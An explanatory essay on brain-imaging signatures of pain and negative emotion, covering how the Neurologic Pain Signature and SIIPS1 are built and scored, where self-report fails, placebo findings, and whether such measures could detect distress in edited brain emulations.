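# Brain-Imaging Signatures of Pain and Negative Emotion as Measures of Distress, in People and in Edited Brain Emulations

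## Pain, distress and the search for a measure beyond self-report

A brain-imaging signature of pain is a statistical model that uses a scan of a person's brain to predict, as a single number, how much pain that person would report. The best known, the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), dates from 2013 and was trained on scans of people feeling painful heat. Related models predict how bad people feel while they look at unpleasant photographs. Researchers use these models mainly to study how the brain produces pain and emotion. Some people also hope to use them to check on the pain of someone who cannot speak, or whose word others doubt. Whether the models could do this depends first on what pain is, and on why asking people about it has remained the standard method.

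### Pain and nociception

Since 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies real or threatened tissue damage or resembles one that does. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, explain the problem with the 1979 version, which covered pain "described in terms of such damage". Taken literally, that phrase required speech, which left it unclear whether newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals could count as being in pain. Three philosophers whom the task force consulted, including Peter Singer, also objected that the old definition confused two questions: what it is for someone to be in pain, and how to tell that someone is. A brain signature can at most help answer the second question.

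Nociception is the nervous system's encoding of harmful stimuli. Receptors in the skin or an organ respond to heat, pressure or chemicals, and their signals travel through the spinal cord to the brain. Pain often follows, but not always. The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* gives the example of people automatically shifting their posture to protect the body from injury, which nociception can trigger without their noticing anything. Conversely, a person with phantom limb pain can feel severe pain in an arm that is no longer there. In the notes to its definition of pain, IASP therefore warns against inferring pain solely from activity in sensory neurons.

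### Intensity, unpleasantness and distress

People can rate how strong a pain is separately from how unpleasant it is. In *Pain and the emotional brain*, Stankewitz, Mayr and colleagues (2023) applied painful cold to the left hands of 20 healthy volunteers for 40 seconds at a time, 48 times each. After every trial, the volunteers rated the pain's intensity and unpleasantness from 0 to 100. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but they differed in 75% of trials. Some of those differences probably come from imprecision in how people choose numbers on a scale, so the 75% likely overstates how often the intensity and unpleasantness they felt actually differed.

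Better evidence would come from changing the unpleasantness of pain without changing its intensity, or the reverse. Two older studies tried to do this with hypnosis, and measured the effects with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks brain activity using a radioactive tracer. According to the review *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, suggestions aimed at unpleasantness changed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Suggestions aimed at intensity, given to 10 participants, changed activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps touch on the body. However, Stankewitz and colleagues point out that in follow-up work hypnosis failed to separate the two ratings, and the effect in the anterior cingulate did not reappear.

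People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, sometimes say that they feel pain but don't care about it. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* describes six patients who had no basic loss of sensation but did not pull away from painful stimuli and reacted to them with no emotion or with the wrong one. In *Can they Feel?*, the philosopher Mackenzie Graham (2018) argues that physical pain makes us suffer only insofar as we respond to it with aversion. If that is right, a measure that tracked pain's intensity but not its unpleasantness would miss what matters most for someone's welfare.

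Unpleasantness is one kind of negative affect, a term for any bad feeling, including fear, disgust and sadness. Psychologists don't all agree on which feelings count. One widely used questionnaire, described in *Affect and the Brain's Functional Organization*, counts anger, contempt, disgust, guilt, fear and nervousness as negative affect but treats sadness as a low level of positive affect. Two researchers measuring "negative affect" can therefore ask people about somewhat different things.

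Distress is felt suffering of any kind, physical or emotional, and pain is a poor measure of it. Body, Kaide and colleagues (2013), in *Not all suffering is pain*, questioned 125 patients arriving at an emergency department in Manchester. Ninety had some pain, but only 37 named pain as a cause of their suffering, or 58 if discomfort, soreness and tightness in the chest also count as pain. Fourteen patients scored their pain at zero but said they were suffering, while two scored it at 7 out of 10 or higher and said they were not. Anxiety was prominent among the emotional causes of suffering, and nausea and dizziness were common physical ones. Even a perfect measure of pain would therefore have flagged some patients who did not consider themselves to be suffering and missed others who did.

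### Self-report and where it fails

If pain is an experience, only the person having it has direct access to it. That is why doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, and why drug trials rely on such ratings. It is also why the definition of pain by Raja and colleagues comes with a note that others should respect a person's report of pain. Brain signatures depend on self-report too, because researchers train them to predict people's ratings and then check the predictions against more ratings. A signature can perhaps help measure pain in people who cannot report it, but its validity still depends on the reports of people who can.

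Infants pose the oldest problem for measuring pain without self-report. Early observers saw newborns respond to harm with reflexes and concluded that pain never reached the cortex. *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* recounts that surgeons in the 1980s routinely operated on infants with muscle-blocking drugs and without adequate pain relief. Doctors now watch infants' behaviour and physiology, and researchers also record brain activity, but these measures can disagree. Gursul, Hartley and Slater, in *Nociception and the neonatal brain*, warn that a sugar solution by mouth may dampen a newborn's pain behaviour without changing the brain's response to the harmful stimulus. The infant cannot say whether the sugar relieved the pain or only reduced the behaviour, and neither measurement alone can settle it.

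Adults can lose the ability to report while remaining aware. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 241 people with severe brain injuries who gave no visible response to commands. The researchers asked them to perform a mental task, such as imagining a game of tennis, while a brain scanner or scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Sixty (25%) produced the expected activity. The true share may well be higher, because the test misses many people. Only 43 of the 112 patients who did respond to commands or speak at the bedside passed it. A few patients in other studies have used mental imagery to answer yes-or-no questions, which is a slow form of self-report. As Graham notes, there is no direct way to verify that patients who can't answer this way feel pain.

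Even sincere reports can be wrong after the event. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) describes a study of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 in six countries. Once each patient was under anaesthetic and had a breathing tube in place, researchers asked them to squeeze the researcher's hand, and to squeeze twice if they were in pain. Eleven percent responded, and about half of those signalled pain. None of them remembered the commands after surgery. A few of the squeezes may have been chance movements, since four patients squeezed only after a nonsense sentence, while 13 squeezed only after the command. But if even some of the pain signals were real, those patients felt pain and reported it at the time, and would have sincerely denied it a few hours later.

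Some people report pain and are not believed. Chronic pain often comes with no injury that a doctor can find, and an insurance payment or a court judgment may depend on whether the pain is real. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, complain that the official definition is of little help here. It ties pain to tissue damage but also permits pain without any, so both the person who claims to be in pain and the observer who finds no damage can cite it. A scan that avoided this dispute would appeal to all parties.

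### What a scanner measures

Most pain signatures use data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. Oxygen-rich blood disturbs the scanner's magnetic field less than oxygen-poor blood does. The signal from that patch, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, therefore rises slightly and peaks several seconds after the neurons fire.

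The scanner records the signal separately for each of many small boxes called voxels. In the cold-pain experiment of Stankewitz and colleagues, each voxel was a 2-millimetre cube. One picture of the whole head had 34 slices of 110 by 110 voxels, a little over 400,000 in all (many of them outside the brain), and the scanner took a new picture every 1.96 seconds for close to an hour. A voxel of that size in the cortex holds a hundred thousand neurons or more, so two very different patterns of firing inside it can give the same reading.

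Software then corrects for head movement and warps each brain image to fit a standard template, so that a given voxel refers to roughly the same place in everyone. It estimates how much the signal in each voxel changed during the painful stimulus. This produces a map with one number per voxel, which researchers can use in two ways.

The traditional way to analyse these scans is to test separately whether each voxel was more active during pain than during rest. The voxels that pass appear in colour, which is all people mean when they say a region "lights up". The picture shows where activity changes when people are in pain, but we cannot infer pain from that activity, because the same region might respond just as strongly to a sudden loud noise. Neuroscientists call inferring a mental state from brain activity "reverse inference".

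To train a signature, researchers use all the voxels together, along with the ratings people gave. An algorithm gives each voxel a weight, which can be negative, so that the weighted sum of the voxels' activity comes as close as possible to the ratings. A region that is very active during pain can get a weight near zero if it is equally active in mild and severe pain. The researchers then fix the weights and test them on people whose scans the algorithm has never seen. This lets them count the signature's errors, which is its great advantage over a coloured picture of brain activity. But a low error count doesn't show whether the weighted sum follows pain itself or something that usually comes with pain, such as attention.

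### From the "pain matrix" to signatures

Researchers developed signatures after a simpler idea, the "pain matrix", disappointed them. The term refers to a set of brain regions that imaging studies repeatedly found active during experimental pain. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks* (Cascella, Siano and colleagues, 2026) lists the matrix's usual members, including the thalamus, which relays signals from the body; the somatosensory cortices; the anterior cingulate; parts of the prefrontal cortex; and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. On the simplest reading, activity in these regions was the brain's representation of pain, so measuring the activity would measure the pain.

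Two kinds of evidence went against that reading. First, many of the regions also respond to things that are striking but painless, and their activity does not always grow with the pain people report. Cascella and colleagues also cite people born unable to feel pain, whose "pain matrix" responds to harmful stimuli about as strongly as anyone else's, so the matrix can evidently be active without pain. The second kind comes from brain damage. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a man whose illness had damaged the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala (a region important for fear) on both sides of the brain. Four times he put a hand in painfully cold water, and each time he reported pain, grimaced and pulled away much as a healthy person would. He is a single patient, and his brain may have reorganised after the illness, but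 evidently a person can still feel pain with several main parts of the matrix destroyed.

Many researchers concluded that they had been looking too coarsely, not that fMRI was the wrong instrument. They thought the information might lie in the pattern of activity within and across regions, including regions not previously linked to pain. Researchers applied the same idea to emotion. In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015) trained a model on reactions to unpleasant photographs. The model's weights were spread over many brain systems, and no single system was necessary or sufficient for the prediction.

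### An edited copy

A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its workings. Emulations of human brains remain hypothetical. If one existed, its owners could copy it like any other file and edit it by deliberately changing its simulated circuits, for instance to improve an ability. Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation could feel anything, but that possibility is enough to raise the worry that follows.

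Suppose the owners weaken the circuits behind boredom and fatigue so that a copy can concentrate for longer. The copy works well and, when asked, says it feels fine. That may be true. But the edit may also have affected the circuits the original used to notice its discomfort or put it into words, in which case the copy could be suffering and sincerely deny it. The anaesthetised patients are the closest of the human cases, since some of them signalled pain and afterwards had no memory of being asked. In an emulation, the gap between feeling and report could be permanent, even if nobody intended it.

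A signature is an appealing alternative to self-report because it doesn't depend on what the copy says, and every simulated neuron can be inspected, so there would be plenty of data. But researchers set a signature's weights by matching brain activity to the reports of ordinary people, and an edit may change how activity relates to feeling. Normally they would recalibrate by asking the subject, but here the subject's answers are in doubt. There is no emulated person to test, so any conclusion has to be inferred from the human evidence. We therefore need to establish first what a signature measures in people, and then whether it still measures that after the brain is changed.

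## How a brain signature of pain is built and scored

The NPS is a list of numbers, one for each voxel in a chosen set of brain regions. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, derived these numbers from scans of 20 healthy volunteers and then tested them on 94 other people. Other researchers had already predicted pain from brain scans, first in a 2010 article according to the review *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain*. The review also describes a later model that told painful from painless heat with 86.6% accuracy in its first round of testing, but only 74.6% on a separate set of scans. The main reason to take the results of Wager and colleagues seriously is that they fixed their numbers after one experiment and used them unchanged in three more.

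### Heat, ratings and maps

The researchers first found, for each volunteer, the four temperatures that the person rated 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale. Level 1 was harmless warmth, and the other three levels hurt. The temperatures averaged 41.0, 43.3, 45.4 and 47.1°C, but people differed enough that one person's temperature for mild pain could be higher than another's for moderate pain.

In the scanner, each volunteer felt each temperature on the left forearm 12 times, in random order. Each trial began with a warning and 8 seconds of waiting, followed by 10 seconds of heat. After a rest, the volunteer had 4 seconds to recall the pain and rate it.

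The researchers then averaged each person's 12 trials at each level into a single activity map. A single fMRI trial is very noisy, but random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials averaged, so a 12-trial average has less than a third of the noise of one trial. Twenty people with four maps each gave 80 maps, each paired with a rating.

Because the researchers calibrated each person's temperatures to produce the same four ratings, almost all the variation in ratings was within people. The data contained many examples of how a person's brain activity differs between mild and severe pain, but hardly any of people who hurt more overall than others. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* likewise describes the NPS as a tool for detecting differences within individuals, and it uses a separately trained model to study differences between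 people.

### Choosing the regions

Wager and colleagues consulted NeuroSynth, a database that pools the results of published imaging studies, and kept only the brain regions that those studies had repeatedly linked to pain. The set of voxels they kept is called a mask, and voxels outside it do not affect the score.

A mask makes the algorithm less likely to rely on chance correlations between the ratings and activity in irrelevant parts of the brain. But the signature can't detect pain-related activity outside the mask, so it depends on earlier researchers having identified the right regions. Wielgosz and colleagues, in *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training*, contrast the NPS in this respect with SIIPS1, a later pain signature whose developers used the whole brain.

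### From maps to weights

The next step was to find the weights, which ordinary regression can't do because there are far more voxels than maps. Suppose there were two voxels and one map, with an activity of 1 in both voxels and a rating of 4. Weights of 2 and 2 would predict the rating perfectly, but so would 4 and 0, or 100 and −96. With thousands of voxels and 80 maps, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and most of them would be useless for predicting anyone else's ratings.

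Wager and colleagues dealt with this using a method called LASSO-PCR, where PCR stands for principal components regression. Voxels tend to rise and fall together, so much of the information in a map is redundant. A principal component is a pattern across all the voxels that captures some of this shared variation. The first component accounts for as much as possible of the difference between the maps, the next for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The computer finds these components without using the ratings. Eighty maps yield at most 80 components, so the computer can describe each map with at most 80 numbers, each giving how strongly the map shows one component.

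The algorithm then uses the components to predict the ratings. Each component gets a coefficient, and here the LASSO ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") comes in. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The LASSO adds a penalty for the size of the coefficients, and minimises

sum of (rating − prediction)² + λ × sum of |coefficient|

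where λ sets how severe the penalty is. Every unit of coefficient costs the same, so a component that barely improves the prediction isn't worth even a small coefficient, and the algorithm sets it to exactly zero. A larger λ eliminates more components.

Researchers have to decide how to set λ. *Neural signatures of emotional inference and experience align during social consensus* used the default settings in the software that had produced the NPS. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* instead re-estimated λ in every round of testing to minimize the error. Two teams could therefore get somewhat different signatures from the same scans.

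Chang and colleagues, who used LASSO-PCR to build a signature of negative emotion, describe two more steps. The penalty makes even the useful coefficients too small, so the algorithm estimates those again by ordinary regression. It then converts the coefficients into one weight per voxel by multiplying each component's pattern by its coefficient and adding the patterns together. In their study, the method reduced 352,328 voxels to 121 components before any prediction began.

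In the NPS, regions with reliably positive weights include the secondary somatosensory cortex, the front and back of the insula, the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the upper part of the anterior cingulate. Other voxels have negative weights, so more activity there lowers the predicted pain. Wielgosz and colleagues interpret a negative weight as a sign that pain reduces activity in that voxel, but a negative weight can also cancel noise in other voxels. For example, if one voxel's signal reflects pain plus scanner drift and a second voxel's reflects only the drift, subtracting the second from the first leaves pain alone. The second voxel then gets a weight of −1 even though it has nothing to do with pain. The weights therefore can't be read as a map of where pain happens in the brain.

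The published picture is also incomplete, because the score uses all the weights but the picture shows only the voxels that passed a bootstrap test. In this test, Wager and colleagues repeated the training on many random resamples of the data and checked which weights stayed stable.

### Testing on people left out

A model can always do well on the data used to build it, so the researchers tested theirs on people it hadn't been trained on. They trained it on 19 participants, used it to predict the ratings of the twentieth, and repeated this until each participant had been left out once. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* used the same procedure for a signature of people's responses to the pain of others. The test has to leave out all of a person's maps because maps from the same brain resemble each other. If a model were trained on three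 of someone's maps, its accuracy on the fourth would overstate its accuracy on new people.

On average, the predictions were off by 0.96 points on the nine-point scale, and they correlated with the actual ratings at 0.74. Always guessing 4, the midpoint of the four target ratings, would have been off by about 2 points, so using the scans cut the error roughly in half. But all 20 people were in the same scanner and felt the same kind of heat on the same arm, so leaving each person out in turn could not show whether the weights would work under other conditions.

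### Calculating a score

To score a new person, researchers multiply the activity in each voxel of that person's map by the voxel's weight and add up the results:

score = (weight₁ × activity₁) + (weight₂ × activity₂) + … + (weightₙ × activityₙ)

Mathematicians call this a dot product. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that a signature covered just three regions, with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. During painful heat, someone's activity in these regions is 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0. The score is then 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.90. That is above 1.40, the cut-off that best separated painful heat from warmth in Wager and colleagues' first experiment, so we would classify the scan as painful. If activity during warmth was 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the score would be 0.98, and we would classify that scan as painless. (Only the cut-off is real here.)

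Regression also produces a constant, which has to be added to the sum to get a predicted rating. Researchers often leave it out because it shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't affect comparisons. A score of 1.90 without the constant therefore does not mean 1.9 points on the rating scale.

Very different brain states can have the same score, so you can't tell from the score which regions produced it. In the example, activity of 0.5, 0.8 and 3.0 would also give 1.90, even though two of the regions are now much less active and the third is three times as active.

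The score also depends on the overall size of the signal. If a different scanner halved every activity value, the painful scan would score 0.95 and fall below the cut-off, though the person felt the same. Chang and colleagues describe calculating the correlation between the activity map and the weights instead. The correlation always lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on the overall size of the response. But if worse pain mostly produces a stronger version of the same pattern, leaving out size removes most of the information about how bad the pain is.

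Because the formula only multiplies and adds, the score of a difference between two maps equals the difference between their scores. Wielgosz and colleagues used this property by subtracting each person's warm map from their hot map and scoring the result. Researchers can also score each successive scanner image, as *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* did to track the NPS score during a painful stimulus.

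### The threshold test and the forced-choice test

One way to use a score is a threshold test, which classifies a scan as painful if its score is above a fixed cut-off. The test's sensitivity is the share of painful cases that score above the cut-off, and its specificity is the share of painless cases that don't. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Wager and colleagues tried the whole range of cut-offs and, in most of their comparisons, reported the one that produced the fewest errors. This overstates the test's accuracy, because they chose the cut-off using the same data on which they measured accuracy.

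A forced-choice test compares two scans from the same person and labels the one with the higher score as more painful. It needs no cut-off score, and guessing would be right half the time. Sensitivity and specificity are equal because every mistake misses the more painful scan and mislabels the less painful one.

The forced-choice test does better because it compares scores within each person. Suppose one volunteer scores 2.6 during painful heat and 1.6 during warmth, while another scores 1.2 and 0.5. A threshold test with a cut-off of 1.40 wrongly classifies the first person's warmth as pain and misses the second person's pain. The forced-choice test classifies both correctly, since each person scores higher during pain than during warmth.

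A rough example shows how much more accurate a forced-choice test can be than a threshold test. Suppose that painful heat raises a person's score by 1 on average, that people's general level of scoring varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that random noise in each scan has a standard deviation of 0.4. Both kinds of variation affect a threshold test, giving a combined standard deviation of 0.64. If the variation is normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the two averages gives the right answer about 78% of the time. A forced-choice test compares two scans from the same person, so the person's general level cancels out. Only the noise from the two scans remains, and the test is right about 96% of the time. Even if everyone had the same general level, the threshold test would be right only 89% of the time, because it uses one scan instead of two.

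Wager and colleagues add that forced choice does not depend on people using the rating scale in the same way, or on different scanners producing signals of the same size. But it does require a second scan of the same person in a different state, and someone in constant pain may have no painless state for comparison. The test also can't be used to determine whether either scan shows pain, because it always selects one of them. In the second experiment, it separated strong warmth from mild warmth in 100% of cases, although the participants had said that neither hurt.

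### Results of the four experiments

All percentages in the table come from Wager and colleagues. "Carried over" means that they used the cut-off from the first experiment unchanged.

| Comparison | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (20 people)** | | | | |
| Painful heat or warmth | 1.40 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Painful heat or waiting for it | 0.36 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
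| Painful heat or recalling it | 0.54 | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| **Second scanner (33 people)** | | | | |
| Painful or painless heat | 1.32 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Clear pain or heat near the pain threshold | 2.50 | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Strong or mild warmth | 1.00 | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| **Romantic rejection (40 people)** | | | | |
| Painful heat or warmth | 1.40, carried over | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Painful heat or photo of ex-partner | 1.40, carried over | 85% | 73% | 95% |
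| Photo of ex-partner or of friend | 1.40, carried over | 27% | 88% | 56% |
| **Remifentanil (21 people)** | | | | |
| Painful heat or warmth, before the drug | 1.40, carried over | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Painful heat or warmth, during the drug | 1.61 | 86% | 62% | 76% |

The first experiment's comparisons with waiting and recall are the easiest to pass. Nothing hot was touching the skin at those moments, so a measure that only detected heat would also have passed. Warmth is a better control because it also stimulates the skin. The paper gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100% for the perfect forced-choice results, but a test that makes no errors in 20 people could still have a true error rate as high as 14%.

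The second experiment tested whether the score follows pain or just temperature. Each of the 33 participants received 75 stimuli at six temperatures, from 44.3 to 49.3°C. After each one, they said whether it had hurt, then rated how painful or how warm it had been. The scanner had a stronger magnet (3 tesla instead of 1.5), so the researchers re-estimated the cut-off as 1.32. The score correlated with reported intensity at 0.73 and with temperature at 0.65. After the researchers adjusted for temperature, the score still predicted how painful the painful stimuli felt, but not how warm the painless ones felt. The score therefore follows something about the experience of pain beyond the heat itself, at least within the range tested.

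The signature worked best for stronger pain. In a forced-choice test, it ranked 48.3°C above 47.3°C in every participant and 49.3°C above 48.3°C in 90% of them, with only four trials at the highest temperature. It distinguished between the lowest temperatures little better than chance.

Those participants were exposed only to heat, whereas the third experiment also tested social rejection. It included 40 people who had recently been through a breakup and still felt intensely rejected. They felt painful heat and warmth, and saw photos of their ex-partner and of a close friend. Seeing the ex-partner rather than the friend made them feel worse by about as much as feeling painful heat rather than warmth, and it activated many of the same regions. Even so, the score did not distinguish the two photos in the forced-choice test. When the researchers applied the weights within single regions, such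 as the anterior insula, the score still separated heat from rejection with about 78% accuracy, even though both had activated the region. The score evidently depended on the pattern of activity within the region, not just the amount.

This result supports the claim that the NPS does not simply measure feeling bad. It also means that people can be in considerable emotional distress without raising their score much. But 27% of scores were above the cut-off for pain when people saw the photo of the ex-partner, and 12% were above it when they saw the photo of the friend. Anyone using the test in practice would need to know how often painless experiences produce a high score.

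In the fourth experiment, 21 people received remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller, through a drip during two series of 36 stimuli, half painful and half warm. Participants knew they were getting the drug in the open series, but the researchers told them they were getting none in the hidden series. Each time, the drip started after six stimuli and stopped after 24. The researchers estimated the drug's concentration in the brain using a model of how the body absorbs and clears it. The score fell as the concentration rose, and was down by 53% at the peak. The fall was the same in both series, even though people often report less pain when they expect a painkiller to work.

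Accuracy before the drug was lower than in the first experiment, which the researchers expected because they had only three trials per condition to average. The threshold figures are uncertain because the paper's table gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 81%, but its text gives 95% and 62%.

The cut-offs in the table vary widely. Within the second experiment, the best cut-off was 1.32 for separating painful from painless heat, but 2.50 for separating clear pain from heat near the pain threshold, so a scan with a score of 2.0 would count as painful in the first comparison but not in the second. When the researchers applied the 1.40 cut-off to new people, specificity for painful heat against warmth fell from 95% to about 80%. Averaging fewer trials may explain some of this fall, but any real test would have to use a cut-off chosen in advance. Wager and colleagues say that the threshold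 test would be useful in more clinical situations than forced choice, though it predicts less well.

Other laboratories have since applied the same weights to scans of their own volunteers. Wielgosz and colleagues applied heat to participants' wrists and report that the NPS distinguished pain from anticipation with 79% accuracy and from recovery with 76%. Both figures are respectable but well below those from the original experiment.

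### What the signature takes from the ratings

LASSO-PCR finds the weights that best predict whatever numbers researchers give it, and those numbers need not be pain ratings. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* used the same method to predict scores for people's facial expressions instead. The resulting signature predicts how much someone grimaces, which may not match how much pain the person would report.

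The NPS therefore predicts ratings, including any flaws in them. A rating reflects the sensation, a few seconds of memory, and a decision about which number fits. If all 20 volunteers had understated their severe pain by a point, the algorithm would have found weights that predicted the understated numbers. Leaving out one person at a time would not have exposed the error, because the left-out person's ratings would have been understated too.

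The volunteers also gave a single rating for how intense each stimulus was, so the training did not favor activity related to unpleasantness over activity related to intensity. In someone with pain asymbolia, the score might reflect only intensity.

The weights describe how activity is related to pain ratings in a typical healthy brain. Wager and colleagues warn that such signatures could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain. A low score may mean that a person is not in pain, or that their brain produces pain differently from the brains of the 20 volunteers.

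## Which parts of pain the signatures track and which they miss

The NPS was trained on pain ratings that varied mainly with temperature, so it was unlikely to capture other influences on pain, such as people's expectations or how they think about what they feel. Researchers have since tested it on other kinds of pain and on several treatments, and have trained new signatures to predict the parts of pain it misses.

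### Pain from internal organs

Pain from the gut is harder to locate than a burn, often seems to come from another part of the body, and varies less closely with the strength of the stimulus. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (Van Oudenhove, Kragel and colleagues, 2020) combined scans of 165 healthy people from seven studies to test whether the NPS also responds to this kind of pain. Four of the studies involved stretching the oesophagus, stomach or rectum, and the other three used heat on the skin or pressure on the vulva.

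In a forced-choice test, the score was higher during the unpleasant stimulus for every participant who felt heat, vulvar pressure or stretching of the oesophagus. The same was true of 93% and 97% of participants in the two rectal studies, and 87% in the stomach study. These are good results, although some of the studies compared the stimulus with rest, which is an easier test.

The average score for the stomach and rectum was less than half that for the oesophagus. This may be partly because the rectal studies caused discomfort more than pain, but Van Oudenhove and colleagues also suspect that stomach and rectal pain depend more on brain systems outside the NPS. They trained a separate model to distinguish heat on the skin from stretching of the rectum, so the two feelings share the activity the NPS measures but differ elsewhere in the brain.

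The NPS did less well in a test that used one cut-off for everyone. The test included 15 people from each of 18 further studies, six of which involved pain. With the most accurate cut-off, the NPS detected 73% of the people in pain (sensitivity) and correctly classified 92% of the others (specificity).

### Why the same heat hurts more at some times than at others

A person's pain ratings vary even when the same temperature is applied repeatedly. The NPS explains little of this variation. In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, Woo, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second signature, the Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS1), to predict it.

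The researchers started with 6,740 single-trial scans, each paired with a pain rating, from 137 people in four heat-pain studies. For each person, they first removed from the scans and the ratings whatever the stimulus strength and the NPS score could explain. Suppose the temperature and NPS score on one trial predict a rating of 5, but the person gives 6.5. The remainder is 1.5, and SIIPS1 is meant to predict these remainders.

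The researchers then used principal components regression to find the weights that best predicted each person's remainders. Finally, they averaged everyone's weights into one map, counting people more heavily if their own weights had predicted well.

Some of the positive weights in SIIPS1 are in the insula, the cingulate cortex and the thalamus, which also contribute to the NPS. The two signatures' weights within these regions are uncorrelated, so they use different patterns of activity there. SIIPS1 also has positive weights in areas that barely respond to the strength of the heat, such as the upper inner part of the prefrontal cortex. Its negative weights are in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes) and much of the nucleus accumbens (a small, deep structure important for motivation). More activity in those areas goes with less pain than expected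 from the heat.

SIIPS1's name is slightly misleading, because its scores still rise with stimulus strength. Woo and colleagues give two possible reasons. Spontaneous changes in regions that receive signals of harm may themselves alter pain. Alternatively, the NPS may measure the brain's response to those signals imperfectly, in which case removing the NPS would leave some of that response behind.

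In two further studies with 46 new people, SIIPS1 explained 6.7% of the variance in single-trial ratings that the NPS could not, and the NPS explained 6.3% that SIIPS1 could not. Across all six studies, the two together explained an average of 25.7% of the variance, including the part that both could explain. That was enough to tell a trial in the most painful 30% from one in the least painful 30% about 80% of the time.

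When the researchers averaged 25 trials with similar ratings, the share of variance explained rose to 89.4%. This sounds like a much better result, but it is almost exactly what averaging should produce. If the other 74.3% of the variance is random from trial to trial, averaging 25 trials divides it by 25:

share explained = 0.257 / (0.257 + 0.743/25) ≈ 0.90

The signatures are fairly poor at measuring how much a person hurts at one moment, but good at ranking large groups of moments when the scoring errors are random. Averaging cannot correct errors that all go in the same direction, so if a treatment reduces pain through brain activity that neither signature includes, the average score over 25 trials will still be wrong.

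Woo and colleagues also tested whether SIIPS1 could explain the effects of expectation. In one experiment, 17 people learned that one sound usually came before strong heat and another before mild heat. They rated the same medium heat at 5.1 after the first sound and 3.4 after the second. In another experiment, 29 people learned to associate symbols with more or less pain, and sometimes chose the symbol themselves. Expecting less pain and choosing the symbol each lowered their ratings.

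The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect on pain passes through a change in the score. SIIPS1 accounted for part of each of the three effects, but the evidence is weak. The result for the sounds passed only a one-tailed significance test, which counts evidence only in the predicted direction. The NPS also accounted for part of the effect of expectation in the second experiment, so the two signatures don't neatly separate the body's contribution to pain from the mind's.

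### Placebo treatment

A placebo is a good test of this division because it contains no active ingredient. *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues, 2024), the largest brain-imaging study of placebo pain relief so far, analysed scans from 392 people. The researchers put the same cream on different fingers and described it as a painkiller called "Prodicaine" in one place and as an inactive control in the other. To make people believe in Prodicaine, the researchers showed them invented ratings attributed to earlier participants and secretly applied less heat to the skin with the supposed painkiller.

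In the scanner, the heat was the same for both creams. On average, participants rated it 0.129 with Prodicaine and 0.183 with the control cream, on a scale where 0.061 means weak pain and 0.172 means moderate pain. Their ratings of painful pressure also fell by more than a quarter, even though the researchers had never used pressure when building up the participants' belief in Prodicaine.

The NPS score did not fall, though the study was large enough to have a better than 80% chance of detecting even a very small effect. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect over some effect by 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure. SIIPS1 scores did fall for both kinds of pain, but by much less than the ratings.

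Earlier research had produced similar results. Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, pooled scans of 603 people from 20 studies and found that placebos reduced pain-related activity in many parts of the brain, but only slightly. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues cite an equally large analysis of the NPS itself, in which the placebo effect was 0.08 standard deviations on the score and 0.66 on the ratings. Only three of the 20 studies individually found an effect on the score.

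Scores could fall in the people who get the most relief even if the average change is near zero. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 409 people in 16 of the pooled studies. People who reported more relief showed larger falls in both scores, but the correlations were about 0.16, so each score explained less than 3% of the variance in relief. The correlation with the NPS seemed stronger in studies that had both promised relief verbally and secretly reduced the stimulus so that people experienced it. The evidence for that difference was borderline, and Botvinik-Nezer's team used both methods without lowering the average NPS score.

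Even these weak correlations may not be due to the placebo. If someone's "Prodicaine" finger happens to be less sensitive than their control finger, both their rating and their NPS score will be lower there, whatever they believe about the cream.

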